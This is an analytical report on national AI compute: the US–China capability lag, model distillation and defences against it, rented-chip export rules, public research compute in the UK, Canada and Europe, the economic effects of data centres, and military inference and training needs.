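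Release dates can also give a misleading measure of the American lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to it because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The lead also drops on the day of a major Chinese release and then grows until the next one. An average over a year is therefore more reliable than any single comparison, and most of the recent estimates fall between four and nine months.

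### Distillation

Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions (CNAS, 2026). *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) uses the term in its title for copying that often involves covert access and breaks the original developer's terms of use.

The collection of messages from Anthropic's models has grown quickly. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's count of 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, 151 million of them for Alibaba.

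Distillation saves compute because it avoids the failed attempts of reinforcement learning. The leading laboratory's model may attempt a hard problem many times before it finds a solution, and every attempt uses compute. A laboratory that copies the leader trains directly on the successful solutions, and on the reasoning if it can see it. In one experiment that Hindustan Times describes, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

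80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Under the formula, that increase would reduce the ratio from 16 to 4 and, with g at 13, shorten the lead from 13 months to 6.5. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

But these estimates depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. According to IFP's August report, training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. In that case, a 16-fold advantage would produce a lead of less than nine months, and distillation would have to explain only about two months of the difference between that lead and the observed lag, instead of six and a half.

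Some specialists doubt that distillation matters so much. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), who works at the AI developer Zyphra, says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for the later stages of training, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He thinks Chinese laboratories distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier than paying human experts, of whom China has many. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but that the likely effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported is very mixed.

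New defences against distillation could soon provide better evidence of how much it narrows the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early figures show distillers collecting 90–99% less data, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation closes half the gap, Chinese models should fall further behind as these defences take effect. That effect will be hard to isolate, however, because the United States began restricting China's access to rented chips at about the same time.

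The defences may also fail. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because a developer can see each file the model edits and each test it runs. A Chinese laboratory can train on those actions without seeing the hidden reasoning.

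### Better algorithms and the follower's cheaper path

A country with fewer chips can also try to get more from each one. In the formula, a laboratory that is twice as efficient as its rival halves R, which shortens its lag by about three months if g is 13. Small models can sometimes perform well too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests because its training data was carefully selected.

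An efficiency gain reduces the gap only while the rival lacks it. If both countries adopt the same method, the relative gap stays the same. ChinaTalk finds little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to discover such methods faster, because their richer rivals can run more experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some innovations may appear only at larger scales, so software progress may depend on growing compute.

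Followers also have the advantage of knowing what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how knowledge can spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct a method from public information. Even the news that a rival has achieved something can persuade other laboratories to pursue it. A follower can also buy training tasks and datasets months later at a much lower price, or steal a model. ChinaTalk calls all this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, and suspects that it is worth more to China than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation alone.

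The cost of matching an existing model therefore falls much faster than the cost of building a better one, although estimates of the rate differ. One commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* read some of the post's results as a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost each year. The commenter thought this overestimated catch-up progress, but also thought the usual threefold figure was too low.

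Copying the leader limits how far a country can advance. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead. A follower's progress also depends on the leader's pace, so tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those that come from American models, chips and research. If American companies slowed down, China would keep its homegrown progress but would have less new American work to copy.

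### Running a model takes chips too

Open weights help countries with little compute even more than distillation does. A government or company can download a model that is perhaps half a year behind the best closed ones without paying to train it. For most countries, this weakens the argument for building a large national training cluster.

Someone still needs compute to train these models. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. If the new American rules slow Chinese laboratories, the models that Canada or Australia can download will probably improve more slowly too.

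A downloaded, distilled or stolen model also needs chips to run, and the number of agents a country can run at once grows in proportion to its chips, not logarithmically. If two countries have the same model and the same kind of chips, but one has 16 times as many chips, their AI is equally capable, but that country can run 16 times as many agents at once. This matters most to users who need many agents at once, which is also the main military concern.

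Extra chips can also improve a model's answers. IFP pointed out in its 2025 report on chip sales that a country with more compute can use more of it on each question, which allows longer reasoning and stronger agents. Two countries with identical models can therefore get different results on a hard problem.

Distillation also takes compute. The Frontier Model Forum says that the distilled model's capabilities depend partly on how much compute is available to train it. According to IFP, the smaller a Chinese model is relative to the American original, the less it gains from distillation. Chip controls and defences against copying therefore reinforce each other.

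### Compute for experiments

Training a finished model takes only part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, research and development had a larger share, and most of that compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Researchers use experiments to find out which ideas work before trying them in a large run.

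The cost of training a single model is a poor guide to how much compute a country needs. DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for about $6 million alarmed investors in January 2025, but the figure covered only the final run, not the earlier research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than individual training runs. A country short of chips can gather enough to train one good model, but it will have fewer left for testing ideas, supporting several competing laboratories and serving users.

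The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate, so it would fail if AI systems took over most AI research and the country with more compute pulled further ahead. If the leader's effective compute grew 26-fold a year and the follower's 13-fold, a ratio of 16 would become 32 after one year, and the lead would grow from 13 months to about 16. IFP cites statements from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation of AI research by 2028, but notes that limits on compute or diminishing returns to research could prevent any acceleration. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the American compute advantage to be decisive if AI soon starts to accelerate AI research, but agrees that China would be in a strong position if this starts only in the 2030s.

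### How much a loss of rented chips delays China

ChinaTalk has modelled how much the new American rule on rented chips could delay the growth of China's compute. A three-month delay means that China reaches in June the level of compute it would otherwise have reached in March. The model counts chips in China and chips rented abroad, but only those in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because frontier training needs large clusters.

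The delay at the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops. A rule that stopped half the rented compute would delay China by five to six months. How much it stops depends on which data centres it covers, how many licences American officials approve, and how much compute leaks through intermediaries. Uncertainty about these factors accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

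The most obvious gap is an exemption for compute that companies use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a feed. ByteDance is probably the largest tenant in Johor, so a broad reading of the exemption could leave much of China's rented compute unaffected. Still, some effects may already be visible. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

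These months measure the delay in compute, and the loss in capability would be smaller because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If China's compute grew 4.5-fold a year and its effective compute 13-fold, a six-month delay in compute would set its models back by about three and a half months. Distillation and theft could reduce that further. But a laboratory would still need chips to serve a copied model to many users. The rule applies to any foreign site that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100e, which is low enough to include large inference deployments.

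### Why a national total can mislead

The formula works for a single developer that can use all its compute together, but a country's total usually belongs to many companies, universities and agencies that don't intend to share it. According to the customs data, the United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has about 10%. That ratio of about 7 would give a lead of nine months with g at 13. IFP's ratio of 16 between the two countries' top laboratories gives 13 months. The difference between individual companies can be larger still. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

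Dividing compute among organisations has the strongest effect in small countries. One percent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025 was about 160,000 H100e. A single laboratory with all of it would have had about an eleventh of OpenAI's compute and been 11 months behind, if its researchers and data were equally good. If 20 organisations had shared the same chips equally, each would have had 8,000 H100e and been about two years behind. In practice, probably none of them would try to train a frontier model, though together they could still run about as many copies of an open-weight model as the single laboratory.

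## What a compute gap costs the civilian economy and research

A compute gap has done little harm to most civilian users so far, because they can rent chips abroad or use AI services that run there. It hurts university researchers and small AI companies more, since they may need thousands of chips at once and cannot easily pay for them. Building data centres at home would help some of them, but it adds less to a country's economy than the size of the investment suggests, because most of the money goes on imported equipment.

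### Whether the compute has to be at home

Civilian users need compute to develop models, run AI services and do public research. Developing a model depends least on where the chips are. A company can send its training data to a foreign cluster and download the finished model weeks later, as Chinese laboratories appear to do in Southeast Asia. According to the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), training generally depends less on location than inference does. A developer mainly needs a large block of chips at an affordable price. Domestic chips become important if the law forbids the data to leave the country or if a foreign government might stop the rental.

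A service can run better on chips near its users or its data. Distance hardly affects a chatbot, which takes seconds to write an answer, but it matters more for live translation or controlling factory machines. A hospital may have to keep patients' records in the country however good a foreign AI service is.

Foreign AI services are still available in most of the world. The ITU counted more than 150 countries without a data centre suited to advanced AI development, so nearly everyone in those countries who uses a leading model relies on chips abroad. Casual use takes few chips, but business use and AI agents need far more, so a country that relies on foreign services has more to lose as its companies move from chatbots to agents.

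Scientists can also use a supercomputer in another country over the internet. British researchers do this through EuroHPC, the European partnership for shared supercomputers. But universities can rarely afford to rent large numbers of chips at commercial prices, so they depend on governments to pay for machines or to negotiate a share of someone else's.

### Shortages and high prices

In 2025 the UK government described its public research systems as "routinely oversubscribed". It said that some researchers looked elsewhere for compute and others chose less ambitious projects. Most of the systems were due to reach end of life within 18 months. The government was making the case for up to £2 billion of new spending, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

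Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says in BetaKit's *Q&A* that small and medium-sized companies find compute "really hard to get", partly because big companies buy up the capacity of large projects. According to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*, his government expected a couple of hundred requests for help with compute costs and received 1,500.

Those requests are better evidence of high prices than of unavailable chips. Under the current rules, applicants must already have a contract with a compute provider, so a company that could not find chips could not apply. And many companies will ask for help when a government offers to pay half the bill.

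China is the clearest case of blocked access, because its laboratories cannot freely buy the best American chips. Most companies elsewhere have other problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI use is growing rapidly but most American firms still use it lightly or not at all. If firms in the country with the most compute are slow to adopt AI, extra chips alone would probably do little for similar firms in other countries.

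### Supercomputers, AI and scientific discovery

In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025), Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov examined whether scientists who use both AI and a supercomputer produce more original work. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for 203 AI terms and found about 5.2 million papers from 2000 to 2024. They identified 227,800 papers that relied on supercomputers by searching the acknowledgements, where scientists often thank the centre that gave them computer time. About 25,000 papers were in both groups.

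The main statistical test used about 182,000 papers that were among the 1% most cited in their field and year. The outcome was whether a paper introduced a new word that later papers took up. The model estimated separate associations for AI and supercomputing, plus an interaction term for any additional association when a paper used both. It controlled for the number of authors, their earlier citations, the prestige of the journal and university, and the country, field and year.

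The interaction coefficient was 0.277, with a standard error of 0.105. The model adds up its coefficients and converts the sum into a probability, so 0.277 is not a percentage. A paper that used neither tool had about a 5% chance of introducing a lasting new word, compared with 7–8% for a paper that used one and 16% for a paper that used both. Without the interaction, the predicted chance for a paper that used both would be only about 9%.

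The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.48, partly because only about 1% of the papers used a supercomputer. In separate regressions, the interaction was 0.32 for the United States, 0.29 for the European Union and 0.10 for China. The Chinese estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or as high as the American one.

This interaction is between two tools used in the same paper and does not measure national supercomputing. Bianchini and colleagues did not record where each supercomputer was, so a Portuguese team using a machine in Finland counts the same as one using a machine in Lisbon. They also left out cloud services, so the result doesn't cover rented chips.

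Bianchini and colleagues considered national capacity only in a separate comparison. They added up each country's Top500 capacity since 1995 and set it against the number of breakthrough papers its scientists published using both AI and supercomputers. Countries with more capacity had more of these papers. But both figures are totals, so a large, rich country will tend to score high on each even if neither affects the other.

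Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that even the link within papers is a correlation. Stronger researchers and elite universities may adopt these tools earlier. Supercomputing centres also tend to give time to the projects they find most promising, which would produce the same pattern even if the machines added nothing. Comparing applicants who narrowly won computer time with those who narrowly missed it would be a better test.

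Most AI research seems not to need a supercomputer. Only about 1% of AI papers acknowledged using one in 2024, though the true share is probably somewhat higher, since the search found only 62–70% of cases in checks at two universities. However, scientists who cannot get enough compute may avoid problems that need it, and no count of papers would include the research they didn't do.

### The public sector's shrinking share

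Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing performance in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset in 2019, but only about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%, and joint projects made up the rest. The true public share in 2025 was probably lower, because governments publicise their machines more than companies do.

The leading public machines improved 1.9-fold a year, or about 47-fold over six years, while the leading company systems improved 2.7-fold a year, or nearly 390-fold. Companies spent far more. The hardware for xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion, compared with about $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems. Companies also build dozens of systems to serve customers. Much of the fall in the public share therefore comes from the growth of a new industry, not from any cut in the computing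 power scientists have.

Universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to earlier research cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Universities can rent chips from cloud companies, but renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can exceed an academic budget. Buying 3,000 H100 chips at their launch price would cost about $100 million.

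With less compute, university researchers often work with smaller, less powerful models. They can study an open-weight model that someone else trained, but they cannot repeat a frontier training run to test how different data or methods would change the result, which weakens one source of independent scrutiny. Governments also know less about AI development when companies own most of the computing systems, because companies tend to publish less. Governments could address this by requiring companies to report the performance of their largest systems and the total extent of their infrastructure.

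### What hosting data centres adds to the economy

Governments often justify data centres by the growth they bring, which is separate from any benefit of using AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), estimates this growth for the United States using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. Americans now spend about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres and their equipment. Furman counted only the part of this spending above the 2015–2022 trend, and that part reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

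He assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports. The share was close to 90% for computers but only about 10% for construction. Imports do not add to GDP because they are produced abroad. The remaining quarter comes to about 0.3% of GDP, about the same as the model's estimate of the total effect.

| Furman's case | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
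| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 |
| Data centres and the stock market boom, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 |
| Extra spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 |

The stock market accounts for about half of the 0.6%, since people whose shares have risen tend to spend more. A country that hosts data centres for foreign companies would get little of this effect, because most of their shareholders live elsewhere. Portugal, for example, should gain building work from the Sines campus, but not much from a rise in Microsoft's share price.

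Furman also notes that the boom reached an economy already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment. In such an economy, extra demand pushes up interest rates, which holds back other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, although Furman does not attribute the whole fall to data centres. A country with many unemployed construction workers might gain more from hosting data centres.

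These figures come from one model and leave out any productivity gains. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* cites a higher estimate from the consultancy Capital Economics, which thinks AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026. Two such years would make GDP about 0.6% larger, twice Furman's figure for data centres alone.

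Trade data also show how much of the spending goes abroad. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to identify the customs codes for AI infrastructure products. These products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports. Tariffs may explain part of the difference, because they averaged 4.5% on AI-related goods and 12.1% on others, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*. Waugh calculates that the American trade deficit would have been 16% smaller in 2025 without the growth in AI trade.

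That money goes to the countries that make the equipment. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that demand for data-centre components has raised exports from the main supplier economies since early 2025. A country can therefore profit from the boom by making servers or memory chips, even if it hosts few data centres. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips have become more expensive, and buyers of ordinary computers probably pay more too, even in countries that host no data centres.

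### What using AI has added so far

A country can gain from using AI even if the chips are in another country, but the gains hardly show in national statistics yet. Carollo and colleagues, in an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, found that AI had only small effects on American productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it.

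CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion from a different measure. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity is the part of growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain, and a large gain from AI should appear there. It grew by only 0.07% after adjustment for how hard firms were working their staff and machines.

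On this evidence, a country that had used little AI by early 2026 had missed little measured growth. That could change quickly. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and AI agents have improved a lot since the period these statistics cover.

### How public schemes share out compute

The British plan provides computer time directly. The Starmer government, which has since left office, promised more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public AI supercomputers, from 21 exaFLOP/s in 2025 to 420 by 2030. If these figures are ordinary peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, the target is about 212,000 H100e, just over a quarter of what Meta's Prometheus site had in May 2026. Vendors often quote higher speeds for AI, so the H100e figure could be lower.

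One part of the capacity is for general use by universities, public bodies and companies, which can apply for short projects. Another part is for longer projects in fields the government chooses, such as nuclear fusion and medical research. The government also reserved time for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

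Anyone can apply for computing time, but the government said it would not spread the capacity thinly. It criticised the older system for trying to keep machines busy instead of choosing the most valuable work. Concentrating the time should let a few teams attempt much larger projects, but it also means turning more applicants away. The early results are access to chips rather than discoveries. By July 2025, researchers had been using many of the first few thousand chips for about six months.

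Canada subsidizes companies' cloud computing and lets them choose the provider. Its AI Compute Access Fund pays up to 50% of the bill, or up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned, for projects costing between C$100,000 and C$5 million. Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees and a plan to sell their product, so the fund does little for university research.

The higher rate strongly favours Canadian providers. A company with a C$1 million bill from a foreign cloud pays C$500,000 itself. It would pay the same on a C$2.5 million bill from a Canadian provider, so that provider could charge two and a half times as much at no extra cost to the company. Under the previous rate of 67%, it could charge only about one and a half times as much. The subsidy may help build a domestic industry, but some of it could go to higher prices instead of more compute.

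By late November 2026 the fund had committed C$118 million to 89 companies, an average of about C$1.3 million each. At that average, its full C$1 billion would support about 750 companies, half the number of requests. The first call for proposals closed in July 2025, but the first 44 companies didn't receive support until May 2026, so for ten months they had to pay full price or wait.

The Canadian government has also pledged 500 MW of compute for Canadian AI companies. It could contract for capacity and resell it, or guarantee the financing of new data centres, but Solomon says it has not settled on a method. If all 500 MW went to computing equipment using Nvidia GB200s, the pledge would provide about 600,000 H100e. Buying and reselling would address his complaint about large buyers more directly than the fund does, because the government could reserve chips for small companies before a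 hyperscaler bought them.

European countries share supercomputers across borders through EuroHPC, to which the EU has committed about €7 billion for 2021–2027. In October 2025 the European Commission added a strategy for AI in science, which includes shared computing and support centres for institutions with few resources. Bianchini and colleagues found that EU scientists publish many papers combining AI and supercomputing, although the United States and China have most of the world's capacity. Shared access may partly explain this, but they did not test it.

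## What military AI needs from compute

Armed forces cannot rent compute as freely as civilian users can, because much of their data is secret and some of their users have poor connections or none. How much compute armed forces need depends mainly on the type of work. At the height of the 2026 war with Iran, the text that passed through Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, in a day would have kept only about 460 H100e busy. Giving AI agents to every regular user of the Pentagon's chatbot service could take more than a thousand times as much compute.

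### Five kinds of military work

| Workload | Scale | How long it can wait | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or tuning models on classified data | About 1,000 to more than 100,000 H100e in one cluster | Weeks or months | One secure site |
| Inference for staff, analysts and targeting | Hundreds to thousands of H100e now, far more with agents | Seconds or minutes | A separate pool of chips on each network |
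| Simulation | Up to a national supercomputer | Days or months | A secure laboratory, for weapons work |
| Cyber operations | Grows with the number of agents | Seconds | On the network that the agents defend, or with a link to it |
| Edge inference | One small chip on a drone, up to about 1,200 H100e in a container | Fractions of a second to minutes | On or beside the drone, vehicle or ship |

Training can be the largest single job, and it is the main purpose of the AI Arsenal's national centres. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved in its final training run for V3, a national centre of the minimum planned size would finish the same run in about a day, a regional centre in ten days and a 1 MW unit in a little over three months. The national centres therefore make sense only if the military must train models much larger than V3 or has many teams training at once.

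Tuning a commercial model on secret documents takes a small fraction of that compute. But some military data has no commercial equivalent. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* lists radar bursts, electronic warfare recordings and underwater sound among the data for France's classified AI supercomputer. No company could have trained a model on those recordings, so the armed forces have to do it themselves. Such specialised models are usually much smaller than language models, though.

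Simulation is older than modern AI, and some of it needs different machines. According to insideHPC (2024), the French atomic energy commission's military division has a supercomputer with a peak speed of 104 petaFLOP/s for its simulation programme. Physics calculations like these mostly use 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process slowly, so a country's H100e total is a poor measure of its capacity for weapons physics. AI is now adding to the demand for simulation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told DefenseScoop that AI could speed up the creation of digital twins, computer models that let engineers test a weapon before they build it. The Pentagon is also developing Ender's Foundry, a simulation in which people and AI systems can practise new tactics.

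Cyber operations need inference at machine speed. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September that attackers can now use AI to chain minor flaws into a serious attack. The Army is building defensive agents, but Stanton refuses to release any agent whose actions its operators don't understand, because one wrong change to a network could cut off an infantryman's radio during a firefight. At present, this condition probably limits the number of agents more than the supply of chips does. He suggested using a digital twin of the network to forecast an agent's effects, which would also take compute.

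### Impact Levels and the systems in use

The US military grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Levels 2 to 5 cover unclassified data of increasing sensitivity. Level 6 covers data up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). "Level 7" is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, handles only unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. More than 1.3 million people had used it by the start of May, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. By September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week. But only about 500,000 people use it nearly every day, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026).

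The published figures for agents are less reliable. The May announcement mentioned hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, but two weeks later Stanley told Congress there were over 60,000. At the end of June he put the number above 100,000 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

The same May announcement covered agreements with eight companies to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some companies were still finalising contracts and that the Pentagon did not disclose dates or payments. In September, officials still described putting GenAI.mil's models on secret and top-secret networks as a plan.

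But classified networks already had AI through Maven. Stanley said in a court statement in June that Maven's users were processing nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, according to Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, on average about three quarters of a word.

In 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces gave Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecoms company Orange a contract for Asgard, a government supercomputer for classified AI at Mont-Valérien, a fortified site just outside Paris. The OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025) records its launch in September 2025, and a more recent press note from the ministry confirms that it now trains models on classified data. How much it can train is harder to judge, because the minister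 who announced it declined to give its capacity (Ruitenberg, *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*, 2024).

French staff have a separate service for everyday inference, the ministry's own GenIAl platform. It runs open-weight models on internal infrastructure and passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. France can therefore offer a chatbot to a large part of its forces without a foreign cloud. The French company Mistral also agreed in December 2025 to adapt its models to military data.

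### How many chips the users need

A simple formula gives the number of chips that an inference service needs:

chips = users × tokens per user per day ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per chip × utilisation)

Suppose one H100e processes 1,000 tokens per second at 50% utilisation, meaning it works for half of the day's 86,400 seconds. It then handles 43.2 million tokens a day. If 1.3 million users each need 50,000 tokens a day, the total is 65 billion, which takes about 1,500 H100e. If agents raise daily use to 50 million tokens per user, the service needs about 1.5 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025.

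Real usage figures can replace some of these assumptions:

- **Light users.** An Army tool gave staff at least 200,000 tokens a month, or about 6,700 a day, according to Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*, which summarises a report in WIRED.
- **Heavy users.** A civilian who writes code with a high-level paid account can use up to 250,000 tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026).
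- **Maven in wartime.** The same article gives a peak of about 20 billion tokens in a day during the war with Iran. Maven had between 50,000 and just over 100,000 users at the time, so each would have averaged roughly 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, close to the heavy civilian user.

| Case | Users | Tokens per user per day | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil at the Army's monthly allotment | 1.7 million | 6,700 | About 260 |
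| Maven on its busiest day | 50,000–100,000 | 200,000–400,000 | About 460 |
| Daily GenAI.mil users as heavy civilian users | 500,000 | 250,000 | About 2,900 |
| All military and civilian staff as heavy users | 3 million | 250,000 | About 17,400 |
| Daily GenAI.mil users with agents | 500,000 | 50 million | About 580,000 |

Providing the entire department's 17,400 H100e with Nvidia's GB200s would take about 14 MW of IT power, which two regional centres could supply. The agents would need about 480 MW, or nearly five minimum-size national centres.

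The table still assumes 1,000 tokens per second and 50% utilisation. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's needs used 55%, which would lower every total by only about a tenth. The assumed speed has a much larger effect. In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of its own service, in which about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. Each chip therefore wrote about 1,070 tokens per second, or handled nearly 5,000 including the tokens it read. Both figures are averages over the whole day, so they already allow for idle time. If the military's token counts also include what the models read, and its models are about as demanding as DeepSeek's, the table overstates the need by as much as tenfold. A much larger model could raise the need again.

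The figure of 50 million tokens for agents is the least certain. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts, so most of its tokens are input it has already read. Chips can store and reuse part of that computation, as DeepSeek's chips did for more than half of their input tokens. Agents therefore probably need well under 580,000 H100e, although still far more than a chatbot does.

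Other factors raise the need. Military staff make more requests at some hours than at others, and in a crisis they are likely to make more at the same time. Maven's token use on its busiest day was about 45 times the earlier peak. Token counts also leave out much of the image recognition Maven runs on drone video and satellite pictures. A command that needs answers during an attack will also keep spare chips at a second site.

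Stanley wants to match the size of the model to the task. A clerk summarising a policy document does not need the largest available model, and a smaller one generates more tokens per second on each chip. In the formula, a model that runs four times as fast needs a quarter as many chips. Switching to a smaller model is also much quicker than building a data centre.

### Why civilian capacity cannot simply switch to classified work

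The United States has far more compute than any of these totals, and in a war it could, for the most part, redirect some to unclassified work. OpenAI says the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil runs in authorised government cloud infrastructure, and a cloud company can assign more chips to that service as it would for any large customer.

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September that the department can't train a model on a classified dataset with compute from commercial data centres (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The secret and top-secret networks are separate from the internet, so a chip must be inside one of them to process its data. To take on this work, a commercial operator would have to isolate the machines, get approval for the building and employ staff with security clearances. Storage that has held secret data can't easily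 go back to ordinary customers.

Software also has to cross into isolated networks, so a developer cannot update a model there as it would update a public chatbot, and the military has to test the new version with the programs around it. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February, it took more than six months to move about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), even though the change required no new chips or buildings.

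Cloud companies avoid some of the delay by keeping sites for government work. Oracle has ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, with services from Impact Level 2 up to top secret, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. Installing more chips at an approved site is probably the fastest way to expand classified capacity if the site has spare power and space.

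Separate networks also waste capacity. Suppose the unclassified, secret and top-secret networks each need 1,000 H100e at their busiest hour, but the three peaks come at different times. A shared pool of perhaps 2,000 could serve all three, while separate pools would need 3,000. Supercomputers are also kept separate. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, is getting one machine for national security work and another for unclassified research, as StorageNewsletter's *HPE to build “Mission” and “Vision” HPCs for Los Alamos National Laboratory* reports.

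This weakens the case for a dual-use reserve like the one Henningsmoen proposes for Canada. In an emergency, a university cluster could soon take over translation or supply planning that uses unclassified data, but not secret intelligence work unless the government had built the cluster to the classified standard from the start. France planned the reverse, offering other ministries and defence companies time on its classified machine. This arrangement is easier to combine with military use because the secure system already exists, but it suits only civilian users who can work under its rules.

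### Central and edge computing

Arcadia, a command system that France is developing as an alternative to Maven, combines large data centres in France with small servers for command posts, ships and vehicles. A French military source told Boursorama's *IA de défense* that the forces expect to lose the connection often because of jamming, so the small servers can work without it. The ministry plans to start deploying Arcadia at the end of 2027, beginning with basic services such as messaging and file sharing, and to add targeting and logistics later.

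The US military has already installed edge nodes linked to Maven for forces in the Middle East. In May, Stanley said the department was speeding up delivery of four more. These nodes can analyse drone footage locally and send a short report of the results, which takes much less bandwidth than sending the video.

Chips at the edge are less productive than chips in a data centre. A vehicle's processor sits idle when the crew isn't using it, and no other unit can borrow it. If utilisation falls from 50% to 5%, the formula implies that the same number of tokens needs ten times as many chips. Power and price also limit what a unit can carry. An H100 and its share of the server draw well over a kilowatt. Many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000, which is less than a thirtieth of the H100's launch price. Such a drone can carry only a small processor, running a model that recognises a limited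 set of objects.

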